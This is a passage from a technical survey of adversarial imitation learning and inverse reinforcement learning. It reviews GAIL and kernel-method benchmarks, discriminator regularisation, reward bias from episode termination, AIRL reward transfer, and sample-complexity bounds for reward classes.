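| Hopper | 4 | 1 | 100 | 86 | 101 |
| Walker | 4 | 0 | 54 | 74 | 73 |
| Ant | 4 | 39 | −46 | −132 | 76 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 13 | 53 | 53 | 107 |
| Reacher | 4 | 82 | not reported | not reported | −61 |

The linear methods did well on the three classic tasks and on Hopper, a one-legged robot. According to the paper's text, GAIL produced the best policies on all the classic tasks, but the appendix shows several ties on Cartpole. The method using Abbeel and Ng's class also scored slightly higher than GAIL on Mountain Car with 1, 4 and 10 demonstrations and on Acrobot with 10. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

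On the harder tasks, extra data shows why the linear methods failed. These are the unscaled scores for Ant, a four-legged robot, and for Humanoid:

| Task and demonstrations | Cloning | Linear, Abbeel and Ng's class | Linear, Syed and Schapire's class | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 4 | 1,612 | −2,053 | −5,744 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Ant, 25 | 3,236 | −5,122 | −3,271 | 4,133 | 4,228 |
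| Humanoid, 80 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 5,096 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Humanoid, 240 | 5,661 | 5,192 | 5,146 | 10,362 | 9,575 |

Tripling the number of Humanoid demonstrations quadrupled the cloning score but barely changed the scores of the linear methods. On Ant, both linear methods stayed far below random behaviour's score of −70. We would expect these results if the class contained no cost function that explains the expert, since more data can't fix that.

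The comparison is weaker evidence about hand-engineered features, because every method received raw states and actions as its features, according to Kim and Park, who repeated the experiments largely with GAIL's own code. A weighted sum of features designed by an engineer who had studied how the ant walks might have done much better. The appendix figures for the five walking and running tasks also seem to come from one trained policy per dataset, so small differences mean little. For instance, cloning on Walker scored 5,947 with 11 demonstrations but 1,264 with 18.

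Cloning did best on Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm moves to a target. With 4 demonstrations it scored −11.0, against −67.2 for GAIL and −4.1 for the expert. Adding a small entropy bonus raised GAIL's score to −32.4. With 11 demonstrations the two methods were about level, and with 18, cloning was slightly ahead again, at −4.8 against −5.0 for GAIL's best setting. Ho and Ermon don't explain the result. Small errors may have less opportunity to compound in reaching a target than in running.

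GAIL needed few demonstrations but a great deal of practice. It learned Ant from as few as 200 recorded state-action pairs, but it also used 25 million pairs from its own practice, and 75 million for Humanoid. Ho and Ermon say this is comparable to what TRPO needed to train the experts from the true cost function. That much practice is acceptable in a simulator but not on a physical robot that can cause damage.

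### Kernel costs on the same tasks

Kim and Park ran their kernel method on the same nine tasks, with the same policy networks and optimiser settings. They used the sum of two Gaussian kernels. They set the first kernel's width from typical distances between the expert's data and the untrained policy's, and the second's from distances within the expert's data.

Both GAIL and the kernel method performed nearly as well as the expert when they had many demonstrations. With few demonstrations, GAIL got noticeably worse on Reacher, Walker and Ant, but the kernel method did not, and its advantage over GAIL reached 41 per cent. The kernel method's smoothness assumption seems to have helped with moving bodies, where similar positions and speeds should usually have similar costs, though the same assumption would mislead a learner on some other tasks.

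Some of the advantage may come from easier training, since the kernel method calculates its best cost exactly and has no discriminator to train. When Kim and Park made five policy updates from each batch of practice, the kernel method still converged on all six physics tasks, while GAIL made no meaningful progress on many of them. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of a smaller class from that of an exact solution.

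The kernel compares raw distances, and Kim and Park expect this to work less well for camera images, where such distances reflect little of what a scene contains. A related weakness is that a fixed distance may not always give the policy a useful signal. *Variational Adversarial Kernel Learned Imitation Learning* (Yang, Vereshchaka and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by learning the kernel during training, which enlarges the class of costs and brings back an adversarial search.

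## 2017 to 2022: how unrestricted neural rewards fail and how they are restrained

GAIL's discriminator can represent almost any cost function, so no engineer has to choose features or a kernel. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers found four ways this freedom produces useless rewards. The discriminator can become too accurate, rely on irrelevant details, reward a learner merely for staying alive, or learn a reward that works only in the original environment. The remedies restore restrictions by limiting how steep the reward can be, how much capacity the discriminator has, which values the reward can take, or which inputs it can depend on.

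Most papers on these problems reverse Ho and Ermon's notation and write D for the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert. GAIL's reward is then −log(1 − D), the negative of their original cost.

### A discriminator that is too accurate

A learner improves by finding out which small changes to its behaviour earn more reward. Suppose the expert holds a joint at an angle of 0 and an untrained learner holds it at about 1 radian. The discriminator

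D = 1/(1 + exp(k(x − 0.5)))

separates them at an angle x of 0.5, and k sets how abrupt the change is. With k = 4, moving the joint from 1 radian to 0.9 raises the reward from 0.13 to 0.18. With k = 40, the reward is below 0.000001 at both angles, so the learner has almost nothing to guide it. But the steeper discriminator classifies the data better, so training favours it.

*Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* (Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2018) describes the general problem. If the expert's and learner's data don't overlap, the best discriminator classifies everything correctly and its slope is zero almost everywhere.

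One remedy is a *gradient penalty*, which measures how fast the discriminator's output changes with its input and penalises the squared difference between that slope and a target, usually 0 or 1. Another is *spectral normalisation*, which divides each layer's weights by the largest factor by which the layer can stretch any input. With common activation functions, this keeps k in the example at or below 1. Both methods limit steepness more directly than weight decay does.

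Peng and colleagues instead limit how much information the discriminator receives about each state. It sees only a noisy code that another network computes from the state. The penalty is the average KL divergence between the distribution of codes for a state and a fixed Gaussian, which is an upper bound on the information the codes carry about the states. Telling two equally common sources apart without error takes one bit, so a limit below one bit rules out a perfect discriminator. Training raises the weight on the penalty when the average divergence exceeds the limit and lowers it when the divergence is below the limit.

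They tested this on a simulated humanoid that had to reproduce a movement from a single motion-capture clip. The table gives the average error in joint angles, in radians:

| Method | Backflip | Cartwheel | Dance | Run | Spin kick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.74 | 0.84 | 1.31 | 0.17 | 1.07 |
| GAIL with noisy inputs | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| GAIL with gradient penalty | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
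| Information limit | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| Information limit and gradient penalty | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Hand-written reward | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The restrictions made little difference to running, which GAIL already did fairly well, but they made a large difference to the acrobatic movements. Noise without a limit helped less, because the network can learn codes so large that the noise has little effect. Each figure averages only three runs. A hand-written reward still did better on three of the five movements.

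### Half a million trained agents

In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) reused data from earlier policies, which cut the interaction with the environment that GAIL needs by a factor of ten on average. They found that the discriminator then overfits easily, so they added a gradient penalty. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) studied methods that reuse data in this way. It called a limit on the discriminator's local steepness a "sine qua non" for expert performance on hard control tasks with a reasonable amount of interaction.

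Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) tested the claim on a much larger scale in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* They trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks, five involving walking or running and five a simulated hand, while randomly varying over 50 design choices. For each choice they reported the 95th percentile of performance, which is roughly the best result a designer could expect from trying 13 random settings of the other choices.

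Spectral normalisation was the best of seven regularisers overall. Gradient penalties did slightly worse, level with weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The researchers had not seen weight decay or dropout, both standard methods, in earlier work on adversarial imitation. On the four easiest tasks, which earlier papers had relied on, agents did excellently with no explicit regulariser.

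So a steepness limit is not strictly necessary, but some restraint may be. The unregularised discriminators did best with a learning rate of 0.000001, 100 to 300 times lower than the best rate for the policy. Orsini and colleagues suspect that such slow training itself regularises the discriminator. A discriminator that changes slowly is less able to become too accurate before the policy catches up.

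Regularisation mattered more on the harder tasks, and more for human demonstrations than for those of trained policies. Smaller discriminators and lower learning rates also worked better with human demonstrations. People pause, vary their speed and sometimes stop early, which gives a discriminator more peculiarities to memorise. Only two environments, opening a door and hammering a nail, had usable human data, so the evidence about human demonstrations is suggestive at best, but it casts doubt on the many experiments that use only demonstrations generated by programs.

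The ranking of regularisers has not held in every setting. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) tested GAIL on three simplified arcade games, with scores scaled so that random play gets 0 and the expert gets 1. GAIL scored 0.85 with no regulariser, 0.76 with weight decay, 0.73 with a gradient penalty and 0.32 with spectral normalisation. They copied the regularisers' settings from Orsini and colleagues, who chose them for robot control, so better tuning might have helped. With spectral normalisation, the score rose to 0.80 when they replaced GAIL's reward formula with one bounded between 0 and 1. The right restriction on the discriminator therefore seems to depend on the formula that turns its output into a reward.

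Theoretical support for regularisation has meanwhile grown. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) shows that penalties on the reward and the policy together help speed up learning from both demonstrations and practice.

### Memorised block positions

Camera images give a discriminator many ways to tell expert from learner that have nothing to do with the task. Żołna, Reed and colleagues showed this in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019) with a simulated robot arm that had to learn from 100 human demonstrations to lift a red block. When they added a blue and a green block to the scene, the discriminator reached perfect accuracy by memorising where the blocks had started in each demonstration.

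Two further tests support this explanation. The discriminator gave its training demonstrations scores close to 1 but classified 25 new human demonstrations as the learner's. The learner also did much better when it practised from the starting positions in the recordings, which made those positions useless as a clue.

The problem gets worse as the learner improves. At first the learner can't lift the block, so lifting reliably distinguishes the expert from the learner. Once the learner lifts the block like the expert, only irrelevant differences between them remain, and the reward comes to depend on those.

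Smoothness penalties are a poor remedy here. To reward lifting the red block, the discriminator has to extract block positions from the image, and it can then memorise them. Żołna and colleagues found that spectral normalisation helped slightly but still failed with the extra blocks. They add that strong regularisation could even do harm, because irrelevant details are often easier to detect than relevant ones.

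In *Visual Imitation with a Minimal Adversary* (2018), Scott Reed and colleagues had tried to limit the discriminator's capacity by fixing the image features in advance and training only a tiny discriminator on top of them. This is close to Abbeel and Ng's 2004 arrangement, except that the features come from a network with random weights, or from the one the learner uses to estimate values, instead of from an engineer. In Żołna and colleagues' tests, random features made the memorised clues harder to exploit. Combined with a rule that ended episodes early once the learner seemed to be succeeding, they beat behavioural cloning when the extra blocks were present, but this version still overfitted.

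Żołna and colleagues' own method restricts what the discriminator may use. They take the first ten frames of each episode, before the human or the robot has done anything relevant, so any difference between the human's frames and the robot's must be irrelevant to the task. Whenever the discriminator classifies at least half of these frames correctly, training pushes it in the opposite direction on them, until it can no longer tell the human's from the robot's.

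The scores below are out of 200, and both methods cut successful episodes short:

| | Red block only | With two extra blocks |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL | about 165 | about 30 |
| With the constraint on early frames | about 155 | about 180 |
| With the constraint, but without altered images | about 165 | about 10 |

The last row shows that the constraint wasn't enough. In the other rows, the researchers also randomly cropped and rotated the training images and changed their brightness. This adds the assumption that such changes don't affect the task.

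The designer still has to know which frames are irrelevant. Early frames can be treated as irrelevant when a robot always starts by reaching for something, but not when the expert's first move matters. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) tries a more automatic approach, using a penalty intended to discourage features that predict the expert only within the training set. The large comparisons of 2021 and 2025 don't show how well ordinary regularisers reduce this failure, because neither used camera images.

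### Rewards for staying alive

Adding a constant to every reward changed nothing in the two-state world, but it can change which behaviour is best when an episode can end early, for instance because a robot falls over. Most implementations give zero reward after the episode ends, so the learner gains by prolonging the episode if every earlier reward is positive, and by ending it if they are all negative.

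GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), is always positive, while the alternative, log D, is always negative. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a successor of GAIL, uses log D − log(1 − D), which can have either sign. But early in training the discriminator easily recognises the learner, so most of the learner's rewards are negative.

Kostrikov and colleagues showed how much the sign of the reward alone can affect performance. They trained a policy for Hopper, the one-legged robot, without demonstrations, using a discriminator that always output 0.5. Every step therefore earned the same positive reward of log 2, or about 0.69. The policy still reached about a third of the expert's score, better than behavioural cloning. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that a method has learned anything from the expert.

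The same bias is harmful when the expert finishes quickly. In Kostrikov and colleagues' example, the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, where the episode ends. A learner goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The ideal discriminator gives D = ½ for the move from 1 to 2, D = ⅔ for the move to the goal, and D = 0 for the move back, which the expert never makes. With γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a discounted return of 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78, while the detour has a return of 2.44.

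A better discriminator wouldn't solve this. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) considers an oracle that gives a fixed reward R whenever the learner takes the expert's action and 0 otherwise. In the example, the expert's route earns 1.99R, while going back and forth between states 1 and 2 forever earns R on every second step, or about 50R in total.

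The occupancy-measure argument from 2016 does not necessarily rule out such behaviour, because it assumes policies whose occupancies have the same total. Orsini and colleagues note that the usual link between these rewards and measures of distance assumes episodes of equal length.

Kostrikov and colleagues restore that assumption by adding an *absorbing state*, which the learner enters when the episode ends and never leaves. The discriminator learns a reward for this state as for any other. The end of an episode is then worth

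r(last step) + γ × r(absorbing state)/(1 − γ).

In the three-state example, the expert reaches the absorbing state two steps earlier than the learner. If the discriminator compares discounted visits to all states, including the absorbing one, the expert's route is worth 70.0 and the detour 69.0, so the learner gets more reward if it stops looping.

They also tested this on a simulated arm that had to reach a block as quickly as possible, using 600 human demonstrations recorded in virtual reality. The learner failed completely with GAIL's reward and no absorbing state, but soon learned to imitate the demonstrators when the absorbing state was added. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) points out the practical drawback that someone has to modify every environment to include the extra state.

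Orsini and colleagues confirmed the effect. Without absorbing states, GAIL's positive reward, −log(1 − D), did much better than the others on tasks where episodes vary in length, but adding absorbing states removed this advantage. The formula log D − log(1 − D) was best for demonstrations by trained policies, and GAIL's was best for human ones. The researchers suspect this is because GAIL's measure of mismatch has a finite maximum, while the other formula's can be infinite if the learner visits a single state that the expert never does. A robot imitating a person needs some tolerance because it may be unable to match the person's timing exactly.

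The bias was still affecting results in 2025. Chirra and colleagues found that the reward formula log D − log(1 − D) did slightly better than GAIL's on robot control with fixed-length episodes but poorly on the arcade games, where episodes can end early. They attribute the poor arcade results to the formula's mostly negative rewards.

They also searched for a better formula, using a language model to combine and modify existing ones and training a policy with each of 200 candidates. The best was

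0.5 × sigmoid(x) × (tanh(x) + 1),

where x is log D − log(1 − D) and sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Its values lie between 0 and 1. At x = −2, which is typical of random behaviour, GAIL's formula still gives a reward of 0.13, nearly a fifth of what it gives at x = 0. The new formula gives 0.002, less than a hundredth of its value at x = 0. It beat the older formulas on games that the search hadn't used. But it never gives a negative reward, so it still favours staying alive, which happens to suit these games.

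Other recent work limits the range of rewards more simply. GAIL's reward grows without limit as D approaches 1, and *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes a method that caps it to keep training stable. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets both a minimum and a maximum for language models, whose rewards are vulnerable to exploitation.

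### Separating the reward from the environment

A policy can imitate the expert well even if the learned reward is useless elsewhere. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to learn a reward that would survive a change of environment. Their method, AIRL, builds the policy's own action probabilities into the discriminator:

D = exp(f)/(exp(f) + π(a | s)).

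The policy's reward, log D − log(1 − D), then simplifies to f − log π(a | s). Maximising its total is the same as maximising f plus the policy's entropy, so f serves as the reward in the maximum-entropy model.

When the policy matches the expert, the best discriminator outputs ½ everywhere, so f = log π(a | s). Cao and colleagues' formula gives this same reward when every state value is zero, and it transfers badly. In the two-state world, the maximum-entropy expert picks the action that leads to B 71 per cent of the time, so that action earns log 0.71, or −0.34, in either state, and the other action earns −1.24. If the switch in A jams, pressing it still earns −0.34, as much as staying in B, so a planner with this reward has no reason to prefer B.

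Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The function g, which depends only on the state, is the reward to keep. The rest of f has the form of potential shaping and is meant to absorb whatever the environment contributes. In the two-state world, f can take its four values only if h is 1 higher in B than in A. Then g is also 1 higher in B, which matches the true reward up to a constant. A planner that uses g stays in B when the switch is jammed.

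Their theorem says that the learned g equals the true reward plus a constant, and so transfers to any environment, under these conditions:

- The true reward depends only on the state.
- The learned reward also depends only on the state and makes the expert's policy optimal.
- Chains of links connect all the states, as in Cao and colleagues' condition.

The knight's board fails the last condition. Fu and colleagues also prove a converse. If the true reward depends only on the state, any learned reward that gives the right policy in every environment must also depend only on the state.

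They tested the restriction on small random environments with 16 states and four actions. The state-only version recovered the true reward and gave an optimal policy after the transition probabilities changed. The version whose reward could depend on the action did only slightly better than random. In a maze, only the state-only version consistently reached the goal after the researchers moved a wall.

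The best-known test used a four-legged ant. The researchers learned a reward from a healthy ant, then shrank and disabled two of its legs and trained a new policy. With AIRL's state-only reward, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its back legs, scoring 130.3. A policy copied from GAIL scored −58.8 and didn't move forwards. Training on the true reward gave 315.5, so AIRL's score was well under half of that. Rawat and Rust describe AIRL's result as a dramatic demonstration of transfer, which is fair as a comparison with GAIL.

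The restriction also lowered AIRL's scores when the environment didn't change. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, AIRL scored 1,839.8 when its reward could depend on actions and 891.9 when it couldn't, compared with the expert's 1,811.2. On the healthy ant, the drop was smaller, from 1,238.6 to 1,089.3. The true rewards in these tasks include a penalty for effort, which a function of the state alone can't fully represent, so underfitting may explain some of the drop.

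### Where the separation breaks down

Restricting the inputs doesn't stop a network from memorising. Peng and colleagues trained AIRL on two mazes and used its rewards to train new policies in mirror images of them. The C-maze has one internal wall and the S-maze two:

| Method | Mirrored C-maze | Mirrored S-maze |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL | −15.3 | −0.2 |
| AIRL with gradient penalty | −9.1 | −0.1 |
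| AIRL with information limit | −10.0 | 74.0 |
| AIRL with both | −9.2 | 156.5 |
| Expert in the original maze | −5.1 | 153.2 |

In the C-maze, plain AIRL sometimes learned a reward that fitted only the original layout. In the S-maze it learned nothing useful, and a gradient penalty helped only when combined with the information limit. Transfer therefore needed restrictions on both the reward's inputs and its smoothness. The mazes had only two-dimensional observations, and the score of 74.0 varied widely between runs.

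The theorem also has a gap. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample with three states. The middle state leads to itself and to two dead ends, each with probability one third. All three are linked, so Fu and colleagues' condition holds. But the expert can't influence which dead end comes next, so its behaviour can't show which is better. The condition depends only on which transitions are possible, but when outcomes are random, an expert chooses actions by the average value of their outcomes.

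Zhang and colleagues propose a different condition. Let P be the table of transition probabilities under the expert's policy and n the number of states. They require the matrix P − I to have rank n − 1, which excludes environments with two separate dead ends. This condition isn't sufficient either. If the knight makes each legal move with nonzero probability, its board satisfies the condition because the knight can eventually get from any square to any other, but the ambiguity between white and black squares remains. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that a designer can't check the condition when the transition probabilities are unknown.

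They also respond to reports that AIRL transfers poorly when it trains the policy with *soft actor-critic*, a popular algorithm that adds an entropy bonus to the reward. They prove that the bonus makes the learned reward depend on the expert's policy, and therefore on the old environment. They advise learning the reward with an algorithm that has no such bonus and using soft actor-critic only for training in the new environment. Their proof assumes that the expert maximises reward alone. Fu and colleagues instead assume a maximum-entropy expert, in which case the model should include the bonus.

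Orsini and colleagues found that the term log π(a | s) in AIRL's discriminator significantly hurt imitation, mainly when combined with soft actor-critic, and that the shaping term made little difference. They didn't test transfer, which is the purpose of both terms.

Others have tried to relax the state-only restriction. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022) consider it too strict in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*. They let the reward depend on actions, but only through a learned code that contains as little information as possible about how the environment works. Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026), in *ConTraIRL*, train one network to represent the environment's behaviour and another to represent the goal. They report that transfer is still unreliable when both the environment and the goal are new, and their own method needs some supervision in the new setting.

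Recent theory focuses more on where the demonstrations come from. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives guarantees for learning a transferable reward from a finite number of demonstrations. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the learner choose the environments in which the expert demonstrates the task. It cites earlier experiments where environments chosen this way gave more transferable rewards than random ones. For the disabled ant, this would mean recording the expert in several bodies, which is easy in a simulator but harder with a real robot or a human driver.

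## 2020 to 2026: how many demonstrations a richer reward class needs

Researchers found most of the restraints on neural rewards by experiment. From about 2020, others began to prove how much data a reward class of a given size needs. The theorems cover simpler systems than the ones people train, but they show the tradeoff in choosing a larger class.

### Three sources of error

A learner can fall short of the expert for three reasons. *Approximation error* arises when no function in the reward class matches the true reward. *Estimation error* arises because the learner sees only a sample of the expert's behaviour. *Optimisation error* arises when training stops before it finds the best policy for the class.

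Adding functions to the class can reduce the approximation error but never increase it. It usually increases the estimation error, because the learner has to match the expert under more rewards, some of which will reflect chance patterns in the sample. The optimisation error can rise or fall, but it tends to rise too, because a learner using a neural network has to search for the worst cost instead of calculating it.

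*On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) states that GAIL's discriminator class must be complex enough to tell policies apart but simple enough to generalise.

### Measuring the size of a class

Even a single weight between −1 and 1 gives infinitely many reward functions, so counting them doesn't measure the size of the class. The *covering number* is the smallest number of functions such that every function in the class is within a tolerance ξ of one of them everywhere. For one weight between −1 and 1 and one feature between 0 and 1, ten functions with weights −0.9, −0.7 and so on up to 0.9 are enough at a tolerance of 0.1.

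The amount of data needed grows with the logarithm of this number, because the chance that a sample gives a badly wrong estimate for any one reward function falls exponentially as the sample grows. Doubling the number of functions to check therefore requires only a fixed amount of extra data. Abbeel and Ng used the same argument in 2004 for their k features.

For d features and a weight vector of length at most 1, *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* uses a covering number of at most (2√d/ξ + 1)ᵈ. At a tolerance of 0.1, its logarithm is 65 for 15 features and 325 for 64, so it grows slightly faster than the number of weights. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, derive bounds for the other two families:

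| Reward class | Log covering number grows roughly with |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum of k features | k |
| Kernel, approximated by q random features | q |
| Neural network with D layers of width d | d²D |

The network's figure assumes that no layer can stretch its input, which is the limit that spectral normalisation imposes.

Counting weights can be misleading for kernels. A Gaussian kernel corresponds to infinitely many features, but limiting the length of the function still keeps the class small. *Rademacher complexity* measures how closely, on average, the best function in a class can follow labels of +1 or −1 assigned by coin toss to m recorded state-action pairs. For Kim and Park's kernel class, it is at most 1/√m, or 0.1 for 100 pairs. For the class of all functions between −1 and 1, it is 1 however large m is, as long as no pair repeats. In a continuous environment, therefore, more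 recordings never control the estimation error of an unrestricted class.

### Bounds for adversarial imitation

Chen and colleagues measure the learner by its largest gap from the expert over all rewards in the class. They show that, with high probability, this gap exceeds the smallest achievable one by no more than roughly

B × √(log N / (nT/ζ)) + ε,

where B is the largest reward in the class, N is the covering number, n is the number of demonstrations, T is their length in steps and ε is the optimisation error. Doubling log N therefore doubles the data needed, and halving the gap takes four times as much.

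The quantity ζ is roughly the number of steps before the expert's situation no longer depends on where it started. If traffic on Abbeel and Ng's motorway takes ten seconds, or 100 steps, to rearrange, a two-minute drive of 1,200 steps counts as only 12 independent samples. The proof cuts each recording into blocks and treats alternate blocks as nearly independent. It also assumes that the expert's behaviour has settled into a steady pattern, an assumption that suits motorway driving better than a task that ends.

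Chen and colleagues note that two very different policies can have similar expected rewards under every reward function in a small class, as the cook and the bad learner did under weighted sums.

Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, connect the gap to the true reward. If the true reward is a weighted sum of functions in the discriminator class, the learner's loss grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), the effective length of the task. For behavioural cloning, the worst case grows with the square of that length. With γ = 0.99, these factors are 100 and 10,000.

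When the expert is deterministic and the policy class contains the expert's policy, however, Xu and colleagues' bound for cloning falls as 1/m, where m is the number of recorded pairs. This is faster than their bound for GAIL, which falls as 1/√m. Ignoring constants and class sizes, cloning's bound is 10,000/m and GAIL's is 100/√m, so they are equal at 10,000 pairs. GAIL's advantage on long tasks therefore matters most when recordings are scarce. Xu and colleagues say explicitly that they don't claim GAIL is better overall.

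Neither bound is useful for planning an experiment. One term in the GAIL bound is 12√(log(2/δ)/m) for discriminator outputs between −1 and 1. With 200 recorded pairs and 95 per cent confidence, that term alone is 1.6, while the largest possible gap is 2. Yet GAIL trained a simulated ant to walk from 200 pairs. The bounds are more useful for predicting what happens when the class or the task grows than for estimating how much data a task needs.

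### Moments and the length of the task

*Of Moments and Matching* explains where the difference in task length comes from. On a path along a cliff, one wrong step leaves the learner at the bottom, where it loses 1 at every step for the rest of the task. If a clone takes the wrong step at the start with probability 0.12 and makes no mistakes afterwards, its error rate averaged over the 1,200 steps of the expert's recordings is only one in ten thousand, but its expected loss is about 0.12 × 1,200 = 144.

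A learner that practises and compares its rewards with the expert's will detect this mistake, provided the class contains a reward that depends on whether the learner is at the bottom. If it matches the expert on that reward to within 0.0001 per step, it loses at most 0.12.

The paper proves that the pattern holds for every algorithm of each kind. Over T steps, matching rewards to within ε per step limits the loss to order εT, while matching the expert's actions using only recordings can lead to a loss of order εT². These bounds don't depend on the number of states, so they also apply to continuous tasks.

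Learning from recordings alone also requires a larger class of functions, because the learner has to compare actions by the total reward that follows them. Those totals depend on how the environment works and on what the policy does next, so even a simple reward, such as −1 at the bottom of the cliff, can lead to complicated totals.

A third option is to have an expert answer questions during training, as in DAgger, which gives a loss of order εHT. H is the largest total loss that one mistake can cause if the expert takes over afterwards. If a driver can recover from any slip within 20 steps and loses at most 1 per step, H is about 20, and εHT is about 2.4 in the example above. At the cliff nobody can recover, so H is about T and the expert's advice doesn't improve the worst case.

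All three results take the accuracy ε as given, but the amount of data needed to reach it still depends on the size of the reward class.

### A faster rate for weighted sums

Earlier bounds for inverse reinforcement learning shrank as 1/√n in the number of demonstrations. In May 2026, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proved a rate of 1/n for maximum-entropy learners whose reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. It measures error by the KL divergence between the expert's whole trajectories and the learner's:

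KL(expert ‖ learner) ≲ KL(expert ‖ best in class) + d*/n,

where ≲ ignores constants, logarithms and a smaller term in 1/n². The first term on the right is the approximation error and the second the estimation error. The theorem still holds when no reward in the class explains the expert, and the expert doesn't have to visit every state. It does require a minimum number of demonstrations, and every change in the weights must change the behaviour.

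The *effective dimension* d* replaces the number of weights. The two are equal if the reward class is correct, every action has a deterministic outcome and the entropy bonus has a coefficient of 1. Otherwise, d* can be larger.

The driver who takes the motorway on three trips out of four is an example of why the rate is 1/n. After 100 trips, the estimated share of motorway trips is typically off by about 0.04. The KL divergence depends on the square of that error and is about 1/(2n), or 0.005. The loss in reward can still shrink more slowly, because in general it is only bounded by the square root of the divergence.

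No method can beat this rate for estimating the weights when the reward class is correct and outcomes are certain. When outcomes are random, it is not known which method is best. Maximum likelihood should have the smaller effective dimension, but its objective may have several peaks. The maximum-entropy objective has only one peak but may need more data.

Behavioural cloning reaches the same 1/n rate when the logarithm of the policy is a weighted sum of d features. The choice between cloning and learning the reward then depends on which needs fewer features. Learning the reward is the better choice in Abbeel and Ng's grid, where the reward is simple and the policy is complicated, but cloning would be better if the reverse were true.

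### Networks that grow with the data

A designer who can't name the features can let the reward class grow as recordings accumulate. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (December 2025) studies a method that clones the expert's policy by penalised maximum likelihood and then converts it into a reward by least squares, so the relevant size is that of the policy class. The analysis assumes that the number of actions is finite, that every candidate policy gives each action a minimum probability, and that the expert's behaviour settles quickly into a steady pattern.

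For a class whose log covering number grows with D, roughly its number of free parameters, the squared error in the reward is at most of order

approximation error + D × τ/N,

apart from logarithms. N is now the number of recorded steps and τ, the *mixing time*, plays the same role as ζ.

The method can then use *sparse* neural networks, in which most weights are zero. Suppose d numbers describe each state, and the expert's Q-values are smooth, with β roughly the number of derivatives they have. A network with D parameters can approximate such functions with a squared error of about D^(−2β/d). This balances the estimation error, D/N, when D is about N^(d/(d+2β)), so the best network grows with the data but more slowly. The resulting error shrinks as N^(−2β/(d+2β)):

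| Numbers describing each state | Smoothness β | Data needed to halve the squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.8 times as much |
| 15 | 2 | 27 times as much |
| 15 | 10 | 3.4 times as much |

A correct class of fixed size needs only about twice as much data. The paper also proves a lower bound with the same exponent, so a better estimator can't improve the exponent if smoothness is all the designer knows. With the 15 numbers that described Abbeel and Ng's motorway, a correct weighted sum greatly reduces the data needed.

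These rates assume that the learner can compute the least-squares step exactly, which requires knowing the transition probabilities. Estimating them adds errors, including one from representing the transitions with a limited number of functions.

### Many states, few features

Because of the linear structure, the bounds do not depend on the number of states, as in Abbeel and Ng's work. To keep computation manageable, Kamoutsi and colleagues' method also restricts the learner's occupancy measure to weighted sums of a second set of features. The guarantee is relative to the best policy those features allow, so poorly chosen features reintroduce approximation error through the policy.

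*Imitation Learning in Discounted Linear MDPs without exploration assumptions* (2024) studies tasks in which the transition probabilities, like the reward, are linear in the features. The learner still needs a class of value estimates, and these include a d-by-d matrix, so the log covering number of the class grows with d² rather than d. With 15 features, the matrix has 225 entries, which is more than the reward needs but far fewer than a separate value for every traffic pattern would require.

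Randomness also affects how many demonstrations are needed. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) bounds the reward error using the log covering number and the variance of the total reward. Learning from a consistent driver on a predictable road therefore takes fewer demonstrations for the same reward class.

*Provable Benefits of Regularization* (September 2026) covers general convex reward classes. With K practice episodes and N demonstrations, its method's error shrinks as 1/K + 1/N, even when the expert's policy is stochastic. Earlier methods for such classes needed on the order of 1/ε² episodes and 1/ε² demonstrations to reach an error of ε. The improvement comes from penalizing both squared rewards and departures from a reference policy.

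The number of demonstrations needed grows with the log covering number of the class, multiplied by (1 + x)²/x, where x is the strength of the reward penalty on the expert's data. This factor is 4 at x = 1, 12 at x = 0.1 and 102 at x = 0.01, so a weak penalty requires many more demonstrations. The measured error also includes the penalties. To keep their distortion below ε, a designer would have to shrink x along with ε, which seems to bring back the old 1/ε² rate. Foster and colleagues had already proved that ordinary imitation of a stochastic expert can't avoid that rate in general.

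### When the larger class becomes the better choice

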